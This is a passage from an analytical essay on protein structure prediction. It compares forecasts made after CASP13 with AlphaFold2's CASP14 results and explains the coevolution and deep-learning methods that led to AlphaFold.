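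According to AlQuraishi, many academics first feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant insight they had missed. They were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to their own, and then tended to attribute its success to Alphabet's money. They still worried about their careers. People who had spent years trying to make crystallographers obsolete wondered whether they would become obsolete too, and younger researchers questioned whether to stay in the field.

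AlQuraishi considered the result an indictment of academic science. DeepMind's team of about ten had beaten dozens of academic groups with perhaps a few hundred researchers in total. He blamed this partly on CASP's two-year cycle, which encouraged groups to keep their ideas secret until the results were out. He criticized the drug companies more harshly, because they had far more to gain from predicted structures than Alphabet did and had spent almost nothing on the problem.

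The organizers remembered "much excitement and creative thinking" at the meeting. AlQuraishi likewise recalled that his spirits rose as the discussions went on. But he thought people might have gone home a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and its excellent engineering might not give the same boost again.

### AlQuraishi's forecasts

The most specific forecast of the next two years appears in the same December 2018 blog post. AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued from AlphaFold's score, the mean GDT_TS would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", which meant CASP15 in 2022. At that point, he wrote, one could call the problem solved as far as overall shape was concerned. Reaching 85 from AlphaFold's average of 58 on the hardest class would require a rise of 13 or 14 points in each round.

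He wrote that there was "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. Experimenters were not solving new structures at an increasing rate, so the field could not just wait for more training data. He did suggest that combining Xu's distance predictions with Zhang's more sophisticated method of building models could produce a further gain worth about half a CASP.

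Later in the post he put the forecast more loosely, saying that something like a solution was "conceivable within ~5 years". He thought predictors could already do very well on perhaps 30 percent of proteins and reasonably well on another 20 percent. In the May 2019 version, he no longer mentioned two rounds and gave about five years for a mean GDT_TS of about 85, which moved the date to around 2024. He also sounded surer of some progress, writing that the rapid growth in known sequences "virtually ensures" improvement even without new methods. He gave no probabilities, and "conceivable" could mean a 10 percent chance or a better than even one.

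AlQuraishi was much more pessimistic about other parts of the problem. AlphaFold and its main rivals relied on alignments of related sequences, so they described a whole family of proteins better than any one member. Predicting the effect of a mutation, or the shape of a designed protein with no relatives, requires a method that can work from a single sequence. He saw no sign of real progress on this at CASP13 and wrote that "we could just as well be 20 years out". He also could not tell whether there had been any progress towards the accuracy of about 1 Å that drug designers need in the pocket where a drug binds. He thought the question of how a protein moves as it folds was still very far from solved.

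The evidence from CASP13 on single sequences was mixed. DeepMind had tested one of its networks on 27 free-modelling targets from the 2016 round, and the share of its top predicted contacts that were correct fell from 51 percent to 14 percent without information from alignments. But in CASP13, several groups produced very accurate models of a designed protein that had no related sequences. Kandathil, Greener and Jones (2019), in *Recent developments in deep learning applied to protein structure prediction*, discussed why deep networks could make reasonable contact predictions even when a target had few relatives, which they admitted could seem surprising. David Jones had worked with DeepMind on AlphaFold. A forecast of 20 years was defensible on this evidence, and so was a much shorter one.

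### The organizers' view in October 2019

The organizers published their overview of CASP13 ten months after the meeting. They wrote that the long-standing problem of predicting the fold of single proteins and domains was "essentially solved", provided that the alignment contained enough related sequences, usually at least a few dozen. Most protein families had that many by then.

AlQuraishi had written five months earlier that the problem "remains far from solved", but he and the organizers were using different standards. The organizers looked at whether the best model from any group had the right topology, or a GDT_TS above about 50. In 2018, every free-modelling target with a deep alignment (one with at least as many effectively different sequences as the protein has residues) met that standard. AlQuraishi wanted a mean GDT_TS of about 85, measured on the top-ranked group's models rather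 than the best model for each target.

The organizers largely agreed with him about accuracy. "We are still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures," they wrote, and equally far from using predicted structures to help design drugs. They did not say how many years or rounds that might take. They thought deep learning was likely to bring further progress at CASP14, in 2020. They also reported that similar techniques were expected to help with refinement, with estimating a model's accuracy and with finding the surfaces where proteins bind to each other. Nothing in the overview suggests that they expected a single group to reach experimental accuracy at the next round.

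### What DeepMind said it expected

DeepMind was cautious in its public statements. In its December 2018 announcement, it described "early signs of progress" and said much more work was needed before it could have a measurable effect on the treatment of disease. It used almost the same words in a post in January 2020, when *Nature* published the AlphaFold paper. There it still called protein folding an "unsolved problem" and hoped that a tool like AlphaFold might one day help researchers who study rare diseases. It gave no date or target for accuracy.

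In the *Nature* paper, Senior and colleagues wrote that free-modelling predictions "only rarely approach the accuracy of experimental structures". They thought AlphaFold was starting to reach the accuracy needed for biological insight and hoped that others could develop its methods further. The journal accepted the paper in December 2019, less than a year before the CASP14 results. But the paper describes the 2018 system, so it is weak evidence of what the team privately expected from the new design it entered in 2020.

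Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had higher ambitions than these statements suggest. Fortune (2020) traced the project to a night-time walk in 2016 during which he suggested using AI to predict protein shapes. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that predictions needed an average error below 1 Å to be useful to experimentalists, a far stricter standard than getting the topology right. Both accounts came after AlphaFold2's success, and neither includes a forecast of when the team would succeed.

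### The search for other forecasts

No public forecast of the CASP14 scores has turned up from a prediction market or forecasting site. The only known Metaculus question about a particular CASP round, *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), concerns CASP15 and opened a year after the CASP14 results. Another Metaculus question asks about a breakthrough in structure prediction before 2031, but its current probability of 99 percent doesn't show what forecasters thought before November 2020. AlQuraishi's 85 is the only known score that anyone suggested for a future round during those two years.

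*Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* is one review that shows how AlphaFold looked to people outside DeepMind just before the CASP14 results. It appeared on 14 November 2020, 16 days before DeepMind announced its new result. It described CASP13 as by far the most dramatic of the recent rounds and the gains in template-free modelling as the most surprising. Among the leading programs, it named I-TASSER, from Zhang's group, and Xu's RaptorX as growing in popularity among researchers. It described AlphaFold and a South Korean program called GALAXY as accurate newcomers that were "emerging rapidly".

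## CASP14 in 2020: the result scored against the forecasts

The CASP14 results became public on 30 November 2020. AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4, above the informal threshold of 90 for models competitive with experiment. The only dated forecast to compare with this score is AlQuraishi's projection of about 85 by 2022. The only other expectations available for comparison are some that he described after the results were out.

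### The scores

According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the best models scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 evaluation units, and AlphaFold2 produced nearly all of those models. Jumper and colleagues count 92 units for AlphaFold2. Taking the best of its five attempts at each, it scored above 90 on 58 and above 70 on 87. The organizers' trend line for 2020 ran from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest, where the 2018 line had ended at a little over 60.

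AlQuraishi gave the errors in ångströms in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, both for the alpha carbons alone and for all atoms, including the side chains.

| AlphaFold2's models | RMSD, alpha carbons | RMSD, all atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | under 1.0 Å | under 1.5 Å |
| Best half | under 1.6 Å | under 2.1 Å |
| Best three quarters | under 2.5 Å | under 3.0 Å |

The gain was largest on the hardest targets. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*, assessed 38 units, 23 in the free-modelling category and 15 with only remote structural relatives. AlphaFold2's first-choice models averaged 84.6 on these units and scored above 80 on 29 of them. The best first-choice model from any other group on each unit averaged 66.5, only a few points more than the field's best in 2018. In earlier rounds, predictors had reached accuracy above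 80 only on small proteins, but AlphaFold2 did so on 12 of the 15 units longer than 150 residues.

One of the hard targets was ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19. It varies so much between related viruses that DeepMind's first alignment held only 19 sequences, and the team found five more by searching other databases. The submitted model scored 87, while the next best group's model scored 43 and had one strand in the wrong place. Another target was a 404-residue piece of a viral enzyme that resembled nothing in the Protein Data Bank. On a similarity scale that also runs to 100, the closest known structure scored 15 against the true one, and AlphaFold2's model scored 93.

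AlQuraishi worried that the high median might conceal a tail of bad predictions. He then saw the full distribution, in which only five of AlphaFold2's 93 models scored below 70. Two were of proteins whose structures came from NMR, and the other three were of parts of larger complexes. One of these three was a bacterial flagellum subunit that swaps part of its chain with its neighbour. CASP hadn't told the predictors how the subunits fitted together, so the organizers did not regard its low score as a failure of computation.

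For one of the NMR targets, T1029, the experimental structure was in doubt. Another team reanalyzed the original NMR measurements and found that AlphaFold2's model fitted them better than the experimenters' structure did. The team then worked out a new structure from the same data, and AlphaFold2's model scored 89 against it. The quality of the experimental data may also explain some of the drop from 95 to 85 along the trend line. Most of the hardest targets had structures from NMR, cryo-electron microscopy or low-resolution crystallography, while 90 percent of the easiest had higher-resolution X-ray data. The organizers could not separate the effect of data quality from that of target difficulty.

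Human help made little difference to the scores. Jumper and colleagues report that interventions on three targets, including ORF8, raised the average over all units by 1.14 points. By the end of the round, they had improved the automatic system enough that it did as well without intervention. The review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a newly solved structure picked at random is usually easier to predict than a CASP target, so the scores may understate how well the system does on ordinary proteins.

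### How often another group did better

Published counts of the targets on which another group beat AlphaFold2 differ. The organizers say another group had a higher GDT_TS on four targets, while Kinch and colleagues report two. AlQuraishi wrote that AlphaFold2 did best on 88 of 97 targets, which seems to leave nine on which it did not.

Kinch and colleagues looked only at the 38 hardest units, so their count is consistent with the organizers' if the other two AlphaFold2 defeats the organizers counted were on easier targets. AlQuraishi's nine defeats must include four units for which AlphaFold2 had no model, because he counts 97 targets but only 93 AlphaFold2 predictions. Without those four, he counts five defeats and the organizers count four. He was writing within days of the conference, and the later papers have one unit fewer, with 96 in all and 92 for AlphaFold2. If the missing unit was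 one of the five, the two counts match. None of the authors explains the difference, so this is only the most likely reading.

T1029 was one of the two hard targets on which another group beat AlphaFold2. That group's model was closer to the experimental structure, which was probably wrong.

### Group 427 and target T1100

The assessors saw the models months before the public did, without knowing which groups had made them. In August 2020 they met the organizers online to discuss the extraordinary predictions of group 427. Lupas and colleagues, who attended, recall Nick Grishin, one of the assessors of the hardest targets, saying that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

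The suspicion was reasonable, since a group that had obtained the coordinates early could have submitted near-perfect models. To test it, Lupas's group at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen used a membrane receptor from an archaeon, a single-celled organism similar to a bacterium. The group had held X-ray data from crystals of the receptor for almost a decade but had never managed to determine its structure. It entered the protein in CASP as target T1100 to see whether group 427's models were accurate enough to solve the structure from those data. Lupas and colleagues write that "surely there was no way to cheat on this."

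The group had been stuck on what crystallographers call the phase problem. When X-rays pass through a crystal, a detector records a pattern of spots and the brightness of each one. To compute a map of where the atoms are, a crystallographer also needs the phase of each scattered wave, meaning the point in its cycle at which it arrives, and the detector does not record that. The most common remedy is molecular replacement, which Millán, Keegan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement*, describe. It works roughly as follows:

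1. The crystallographer picks a model that should resemble the unknown protein, usually the structure of a relative.
2. A program tries the model in different orientations and positions in the crystal and looks for the placement that best explains the measured brightnesses.
3. It calculates phases from the placed model and combines them with the measurements to produce a first map.
4. The crystallographer uses the map to correct the model and build the parts that were missing.

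The second step fails if the model is too inaccurate. *AlphaFold two years on*, a later review, says that the technique typically works when the model is within about 1.5 Å RMSD of the real structure, and sometimes works when half of the model's atoms are within 2 Å. The program gives a statistical score for how well the placed model accounts for the data. According to Millán and colleagues, a placement that scores above 60 is usually correct.

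A leak could not have helped with T1100, because nobody had solved its structure. A model also had to fit measurements that Lupas's group had made years earlier, so looking like a plausible protein was not enough. Lupas's group readily solved the structure using AlphaFold2's models. Other groups' models had the right overall shape but were wrong in many places, which made them poor starting points. This one success does not prove that DeepMind produced all its other models honestly, but a team that could predict this structure had no need to cheat.

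AlphaFold2's model of T1100 scored only about 80, compared with about 55 for the next best groups. By the organizers' rough conversion, 80 corresponds to an RMSD of 2.5 Å, outside the usual limit for molecular replacement. Presumably a large part of the model was much more accurate than that and a few regions were less accurate. A model can evidently be very useful to an experimenter even if it scores below 90.

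AlphaFold2's models helped with structures other than T1100 too. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, in *Computational models in the service of X‐ray and cryo‐electron microscopy structure determination*, report that CASP passed the models to experimenters who were stuck on seven targets, and that they solved four, three by molecular replacement and one by fitting a model into a blurred map from cryo-electron microscopy. A model also revealed an error in a structure that the experimenters had considered finished. In some of these cases, other groups' models would have worked too. Terwilliger and colleagues later ran a much larger test, which *AlphaFold two years on* summarizes. They took 215 recent crystal structures that the original researchers had solved by obtaining the phases experimentally, probably because molecular replacement had failed. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold models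 succeeded for 208 of them.

### The forecasts and the outcome

AlQuraishi made all the forecasts in this table except the last. He published the first two before CASP14, and in December 2020 he described the next three as what he had expected in 2018.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome at CASP14 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean GDT_TS of about 85 on free-modelling targets, if the trend continued | December 2018 | 2022 | 84.6 on the 38 hardest units | 2 years |
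| The same, with a later date | May 2019 | about 2024 | 84.6 on the 38 hardest units | 3 to 4 years |
| Median RMSD of 4 Å | Recalled in 2020 | 2022 | 1.6 Å | At least 2 years |
| GDT_TS above 90 for most targets | Recalled in 2020 | late 2020s | About two thirds of units | 7 to 9 years |
| Median RMSD of 1.6 Å | Recalled in 2020 | about 2030 | 1.6 Å | About 10 years |
| "A long way" from the accuracy of X-ray structures (CASP's organizers) | October 2019 | No date | About two thirds of units above 90 | Cannot be scored |

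AlQuraishi based the projection in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* on free-modelling targets, so it should not be compared with the median of 92.4 over all targets. The 84.6 reported by Kinch and colleagues is much closer to what he was projecting. It nearly equals his figure of 85, and AlphaFold reached it one CASP round earlier than he projected.

Even this comparison slightly favours AlphaFold2, because 15 of the 38 units had remote relatives of known structure. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of current methods, gives AlphaFold2 an average TM-score of 0.92 on such units and 0.84 on strict free-modelling units, so its mean GDT_TS on the strict units was probably a few points below 85. That was still far ahead of schedule, since a straight line from AlphaFold's 58 in 2018 to 85 in 2022 passes through 71.5 in 2020, about 13 points below AlphaFold2's 84.6.

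Some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as proof that AlQuraishi had predicted the CASP14 result. He replied that he "most certainly had not". The post's projected GDT_TS of 85 depended on a trend that he had doubted would last, and his private expectation seems to have been lower. By the organizers' conversion, a GDT_TS of 85 corresponds to an RMSD of about 2 Å, half the 4 Å that he says he expected by the same year. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a few badly placed segments can inflate an RMSD, but the gap is wide. Scoring only the written projection would therefore overstate his foresight, by his own account.

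He first heard only that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, and guessed a median of about 80. He was impressed, because that would have repeated the pattern of CASP13, with DeepMind doing in two years what he had expected to take four. A few days later someone told him the real figure. He wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid."

He compared AlphaFold2 with the neural network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest persuaded computer scientists to take deep learning seriously. He thought that advance was incremental beside AlphaFold2's, which was more like reaching the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012. This implies a jump of about eight years, which fits his recollection that he had not expected scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s.

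That recollection is weaker evidence than the written projection, because AlQuraishi says he never put it in the 2018 post, and by December 2020 he knew the CASP14 result. But it fits his caution about fine detail at the time. In the peer-reviewed version, he called the distance to perfect predictions on the stricter GDT_HA score "sizeable". He also had little to gain from overstating his own error. His forecast at the time was probably the late 2020s, give or take a few years, though this is only one person's view.

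Success on "most targets" also depends on which proteins CASP receives. In 2022, when there were more free-modelling targets, the best methods scored 90 or above on at most about half of their first-choice predictions, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. Many of those methods were built on AlphaFold2. On that harder set, AlQuraishi's condition of more than 90 on most targets would have been narrowly met or narrowly missed, even two years later.

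### Fold, accuracy and atomic detail

CASP14 looks least surprising if we judge models only by whether they have the right fold. Kinch and colleagues note that in 2018, for the first time, at least one group had roughly captured the fold for each hard target. By this standard the field had almost no room left to improve, and the organizers' 2019 statement that the fold problem was "essentially solved" for proteins with enough relatives holds up well. In 2020, one group could do nearly all of this alone. AlphaFold2's first-choice models had the right fold for almost every hard unit, while those of all the other groups combined did for 81 percent.

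The forecasts were wrong about average accuracy, and the error grew quickly with the threshold. AlQuraishi's written projection for a GDT_TS of 85 on hard targets was two years too late, and his recalled expectation for 90 on most targets was off by seven to nine years. He had allowed most of his time for a few points near the top of the scale, which he thought of as a separate and slower stage of the work. He said in 2020 that he might even have called an RMSD of 1.6 Å impossible without physical simulation.

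Accuracy in atomic detail was probably the biggest surprise, but it is the hardest to score against the forecasts because nobody had predicted when it would be achieved. Kinch and colleagues examined the side chains separately on seven hard targets with high-resolution experimental structures. On a score of side-chain placement that works much like GDT_TS, AlphaFold2 averaged 62.6 and the next best models averaged 29.8. This measure gave AlphaFold2 a higher total z-score than any other single measure they tried. Part of the gap comes from the backbone, since a side chain can't be in the right place if the backbone isn't.

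These were also the scores on which AlphaFold2 was furthest from perfect. In the IUCr commentary of 4 December 2020, the crystallographer John Helliwell objected that a protein's function depends on its detailed structure, not just its fold, and that DeepMind had not yet shown how precisely it placed individual atoms. The assessors' side-chain scores partly addressed this the following year. Drug design may require an accuracy of about 1 Å around a binding pocket, so a median error of 2.1 Å over all atoms did not settle whether AlphaFold2 was accurate enough for that use.

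## The case that the jump could have been foreseen

The ideas behind the 2018 AlphaFold go back to 1994, and academic groups had made nearly all of them public before DeepMind's scores came out. CASP had also measured how much these ideas improved predictions, so anyone who followed both the papers and the measurements had good reason to expect a large gain in 2018.

### Correlated mutations

When two residues touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one can weaken the structure and a later mutation in the other can repair it. Hou and colleagues give the example of a touching pair in which one residue becomes positively charged, so the other must become negative to keep the contact. Over long periods, such repairs make the two residues' columns in the alignment change together. In 1994 researchers proposed inferring contacts from such columns. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*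 (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) reports that CASP has assessed contact predictions since its second round in 1996.

The first programs scored each pair of columns separately. A typical score was mutual information,

MI_ij = Σ f_ij(a,b) × ln [ f_ij(a,b) / (f_i(a) × f_j(b)) ]

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid a in column i, f_ij(a,b) is the share with a in column i and b in column j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. If the two columns vary independently, the score is zero.

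But two columns can vary together even when their residues are far apart. Suppose residue A touches B, and B touches C, but A and C don't touch. If the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and also 0.8 between B and C, then A and C will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because both correlate with B. If D and E do touch but have a correlation of only 0.5, a program that ranks pairs by correlation will put the false contact A–C above the true contact D–E. A folded protein contains many such chains, so many of the top-ranked pairs were false contacts.

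AlQuraishi traces the solution to this problem to a 1999 paper. At the time, the method could be tested only in simulation, because no one had sequenced large enough families of real proteins. Enough data became available about ten years later, and the growth of sequence databases was one of the easier trends in biology to predict.

### Direct coupling analysis

Direct coupling analysis, which Weigt and colleagues introduced in 2009, fits a single probability model to the whole alignment instead of scoring pairs one by one. The model gives every possible sequence a1, a2, …, aL of a protein with L residues the probability

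P(a1, …, aL) = (1/Z) × exp [ Σ h_i(a_i) + Σ J_ij(a_i, a_j) ]

The first sum has one term for each position and describes which amino acids that position favours. The second has one term for each pair of positions and describes which combinations the pair favours beyond what the single-position terms account for. Each a_i can take 21 values, one for each of the 20 amino acids and a gap in the alignment. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this formula a Potts model.

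Fitting the model means choosing h and J terms that reproduce the frequencies in the alignment, both for single columns and for pairs. In the example above, the terms for A–B and B–C already produce the correlation of 0.64 between A and C, so the A–C term is set to zero. The program then ranks pairs by the strength of their J terms, which puts A–C at the bottom.

A related program, PSICOV, does much the same by inverting a covariance matrix. For the three correlations in the example, the inverse has entries of −2.22 for A–B and B–C and exactly 0 for A–C.

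Researchers can't fit the Potts model exactly, because Z is a sum over all possible sequences. For a protein of 150 residues there are 21^150 of them, or about 10^198. Researchers use approximations instead. In *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011) applied a fast approximation to many families. For most of the protein domains they examined, the predicted contacts reproduced the overall pattern of the true ones.

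Their 2011 abstract comes close to a forecast. They thought the contacts could help predict the structures of protein domains from scratch, given a large number of related sequences, which genome sequencing was rapidly supplying. They gave no date or level of accuracy, but they were right about the technique, its use and the data it needed.

These methods needed a lot of data. A 150-residue protein has 11,175 pairs of positions, and with 21 × 21 combinations for each pair, fitting the model means estimating almost five million pair terms. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, methods of this kind need at least several hundred suitable sequences. This helps explain why the first blind tests looked discouraging. Contact predictions showed no clear improvement at CASP10, in 2012. At CASP11, in 2014, only one group pulled ahead, David Jones's at University College London, with a program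 called MetaPSICOV. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* attributes the small gain in finished models at CASP11 to shallow alignments for most of the free-modelling targets. A sceptic in 2014 could still say that twenty years of work on correlated mutations had produced very little.

### Contact maps as images

A contact map is a square grid with a row and a column for every residue, with a 1 wherever two residues touch and a 0 everywhere else. Early machine-learning programs filled in each square separately, using only information from a small window around the two residues. Deep networks appeared in the field in 2012 but worked the same way. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* notes that these networks could not beat MetaPSICOV, which combined the results of several coevolution programs in a shallow network.

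Jinbo Xu's group changed this by treating the whole map as an image. Just as a computer vision program might label every pixel of a photograph as road, car or sky, Xu's program labelled all the squares of the grid at once as contact or no contact. This lets a network use patterns found in the maps of real proteins. For example, two strands lying side by side produce a line of contacts, so a predicted contact in the middle of a line is more believable than one on its own.

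The group used residual networks for this, which had won the main computer-vision contests in 2015. A residual network has many blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. This makes it possible to train networks with far more layers than before, and Xu's had about 60. The group published its paper, *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, in January 2017, little more than a year after those contests.

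*Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019) describes a later network of this type in detail. For each pair of residues, the network takes 501 numbers, of which 441 are raw covariances from the alignment, one for each combination of the 21 symbols. It passes filters five squares wide over the grid of residue pairs, and in some layers it spaces out the squares that a filter covers, so that later layers can combine information from the whole protein. It then gives each pair a score for how likely it is to be in contact. The group trained the network on 6,729 proteins from the public archive, which any university laboratory could have downloaded.

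Deep learning predicted contacts much more accurately than coevolution alone. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* compares several programs on 108 domains from CASP13. For residues 12 to 23 positions apart, CCMpred, which fits a Potts model, got 38.3 percent of its top predictions right. A deep network that used alignments from the same source got 64.1 percent right.

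Deep networks also needed fewer sequences. On 16 CASP13 domains with alignments of at most 50 effectively different sequences, Kandathil and colleagues got 58 percent of their top long-range contact predictions right. They point out that PSICOV needs many hundreds of sequences to do as well.

### Contact precision, round by round

CASP usually measures contact precision on a group's L/5 most confident predictions for a protein of L residues, which is 30 predictions for a protein of 150 residues. It counts only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain, because these are the most informative about the overall fold.

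| Round | Best group's average precision | Correct predictions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| CASP10 (2012) and before | About 20 percent | 6 |
| CASP11 (2014) | 27 percent | 8 |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47 percent | 14 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70 percent or more | 21 or 22 |

If only six of 30 predicted contacts are correct, the wrong ones outnumber the right ones by four to one, and a program that fits the model to all of them will distort it. If 21 are correct, the right ones outnumber the wrong ones by more than two to one. Accuracy rose from the first level to the second in only six years, and most of that rise was on record before CASP13 began. In their overview of CASP12, Moult and colleagues called it the "clearest and most dramatic example" in CASP's history of theory improving models.

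The gain in 2016 was also widespread, which made it less likely to be a fluke. Schaarschmidt and colleagues found that 26 groups did better that year than the best group of 2014.

Published figures for the same round differ by a few points. Some of this is carelessness or rounding: Schaarschmidt and colleagues give the 2012 result as 21 percent in one place and 22 percent in another. The choice of targets matters more. For CASP13, the organizers report 70 percent on the 31 free-modelling targets, while *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives 74.4 percent but includes targets with remote structural relatives, which are easier. In the domain-by-domain results that Kandathil and colleagues list for their own program, adding 12 domains with remote relatives, which average 80 percent, raises the average from 61 percent on the 31 free-modelling domains to 66 percent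 on all 43.

The length of the list matters even more. The best network in the 108-domain comparison scored 70.7 percent on its top L/5 long-range contacts but 45.3 percent on its top L. In *When Homologous Sequences Meet Structural Decoys*, Shen, Wu and colleagues report 41.78 percent for their tFold program at CASP14, but they used the longer list, so the figure doesn't show a collapse since 2018.

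Researchers disagree about what caused the jump from 27 to 47 percent in 2016. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly credit statistical methods that remove indirect links, combined with "largely conventional machine learning", and say deep learning had a marked effect only in 2018. Schaarschmidt and colleagues credit coevolution and deep learning together, along with larger sequence databases.

The 2016 rankings partly support both accounts. Xu's deep network came first, but MetaPSICOV, which used a shallow network, came second. Buchan and Jones (2017), in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, report an average of 43.27 percent for it. They warn that the assessment may have overestimated their method, and their average covers 35 domains instead of 38. Even so, most of the improvement over 2014 seems to have been possible without a deep network. But coevolution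 statistics alone were not enough. GREMLIN, a program from David Baker's group that relied on them, finished 22nd or lower out of 32 on every measure the assessors used.

AlQuraishi adds that Xu's network was not ready in time to affect the structure models in 2016, and that the group with the best models made little use of deep learning. This strengthens the case that the jump could have been foreseen. By early 2017 Xu's group had published a tool that beat MetaPSICOV by what the group called a very large margin. The tool's full effect had not yet appeared in CASP structure predictions, but it was likely to in the next round.

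### From contacts to distances

A contact map leaves out most of the information about a structure. Residues 9 Å apart and residues 40 Å apart both count as "not in contact". Schaarschmidt and colleagues estimate that a protein has between one and two contacts per residue, excluding pairs that are close together in the chain. In a 150-residue protein, that is at most 300 contacts among 11,175 pairs, or less than 3 percent.

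The next step was to predict the distance for every pair. This was a small technical change, because a network that can sort pairs into two classes can also sort them into many. The network gives a probability for each of a series of narrow distance ranges, such as 10 percent for 4 to 4.5 Å, instead of a single probability of contact. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that the earlier statistical methods could not do this.

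The program in Xu's preprint, *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning* (2018), used the average and spread of each predicted distribution to set a lower and an upper limit for the distance. It then passed these limits to CNS, an existing program that looks for a structure satisfying them. It produced many more correct folds for the CASP12 targets than the best group had in 2016. It also correctly folded two of the three hardest among 15 CASP13 targets, where all the other automatic servers failed. Folding 37 CASP12 targets took only four hours on one computer with 20 processors, not counting the preparation of the input.

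At least two other academic groups were also working toward distance prediction. *Deep learning extends de novo protein modelling coverage of genomes* (2018), from Jones's group, describes DMPfold, a program that predicts a histogram of distances for each pair of residues. Hou and colleagues predicted contacts at five different limits between 6 and 10 Å, which gives coarse distance information. These efforts weren't all independent of DeepMind, because Jones had worked on AlphaFold. But *AlphaFold @ CASP13* concludes that Xu and DeepMind probably came up with distance prediction separately. Several groups reached the same idea within a year, so it is reasonable to think that it was a natural next step.

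But the timing weakens this case. Both preprints came out in November 2018, after teams had submitted their CASP13 predictions and only weeks before the results. A forecaster working in April 2018, for example, could have seen the rise in contact precision and guessed that methods would predict distances next, but would not have had Xu's numbers.

### How AlphaFold built a structure

DeepMind's network had 220 residual blocks, far more than the academic ones. Like Xu's, it predicted a distribution of distances for every pair of residues. AlphaFold differed mainly in what it did next. Xu's program reduced each distribution to two limits, while AlphaFold kept all of it and turned it into an energy. In simplified form, a structure in which residues i and j are a distance d_ij apart has the energy

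E = − Σ ln [ P_ij(d_ij) / R_ij(d_ij) ]

where P is the probability that the network predicts for that distance and R is how common the distance is between residues in general. Suppose the network gives a 60 percent chance that two residues are about 10 Å apart, and only 5 percent of comparable pairs are. Placing them 10 Å apart contributes −ln(0.60/0.05), or about −2.5. If the network gives 20 Å a chance of 1 percent, and 5 percent of comparable pairs are that far apart, placing them there contributes +1.6. Low energy is good, so the first arrangement wins.

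Keeping the full distribution helps most when the network predicts more than one likely distance for a pair. If it gives 8 Å and 16 Å equal probability, the average is 12 Å, which may itself be improbable. An energy based on the distribution has minima at both 8 and 16 Å, and the predictions for other pairs can determine which is right.

DeepMind drew a smooth curve through the values for each pair so that the program could calculate the slope at any point. It then added some conventional physical terms from Rosetta, the Baker group's modelling program. From a starting structure, AlphaFold repeatedly calculated the slope of the total energy and moved the chain downhill until the energy stopped falling. This method, gradient descent, usually works badly on proteins because it gets stuck in the first valley it reaches. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains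 that accurate restraints smooth the landscape enough to avoid this when there are many of them, typically more than 20 to 50 per residue. With a prediction for every pair, a 150-residue protein has about 75 predictions per residue.

AlQuraishi found precedents for most of this. Researchers had been deriving energies from observed distances since 1990, and Xu had co-written a 2012 paper on energies specific to one protein. DeepMind's additions were a reference term (the R in the formula) learned from data instead of designed by hand, and a larger, better-engineered network. The network used techniques already familiar elsewhere in deep learning. In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from its simple ideas and half from its engineering.

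But precedents are easier to find in hindsight. DeepMind's team began CASP13 with a more complicated procedure, in which a second network generated short fragments for the program to assemble. The team discovered only halfway through the round that plain gradient descent did just as well. If AlphaFold's developers did not expect this in May 2018, it would be unfair to blame others for not expecting it.

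### Xu's distances and Zhang's folding engine

AlQuraishi makes the boldest version of the case in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, where he suggests that academics already had what they needed to match AlphaFold, but that it was split between two laboratories. Xu had the better predictions because he used distances, but he built models from them in a simple way. Zhang's group still used yes-or-no contacts but had a much stronger program for building models, I-TASSER, which cuts pieces from several templates, reassembles them in long simulations and repeats the process from the most promising result.

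AlQuraishi thought a system that combined the two improvements "would have perhaps rivaled AlphaFold". The groups were competing and kept their work largely to themselves, so without DeepMind the field might not have seen the combined effect until CASP14. AlphaFold made both improvements at once, which would also explain why its advance looked like two rounds of progress in one.

He called the idea highly speculative, and his own account contains an argument against it. AlphaFold used a simple folding engine, which was sufficient because its energy function was good, and DeepMind's early results suggested that a stronger engine would add little. Xu's program discarded part of each distance distribution, and I-TASSER might have made up for that loss, but it's unclear how fully.

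CASP14 provided a partial test. Zhang's group entered a version of I-TASSER that used deep-learning predictions of distances, relative orientations and hydrogen bonds, and it came first among the automatic servers. This suggests that the combination was a natural next step. But by then the group could draw on what DeepMind had disclosed about AlphaFold, so the result doesn't show what academics would have done without it. If AlQuraishi is right, the field would have matched AlphaFold's 2018 accuracy by about 2020 without DeepMind. In that case AlphaFold was only one CASP round early, and its 2018 result was a modest surprise.

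### Does the trend explain 2020?

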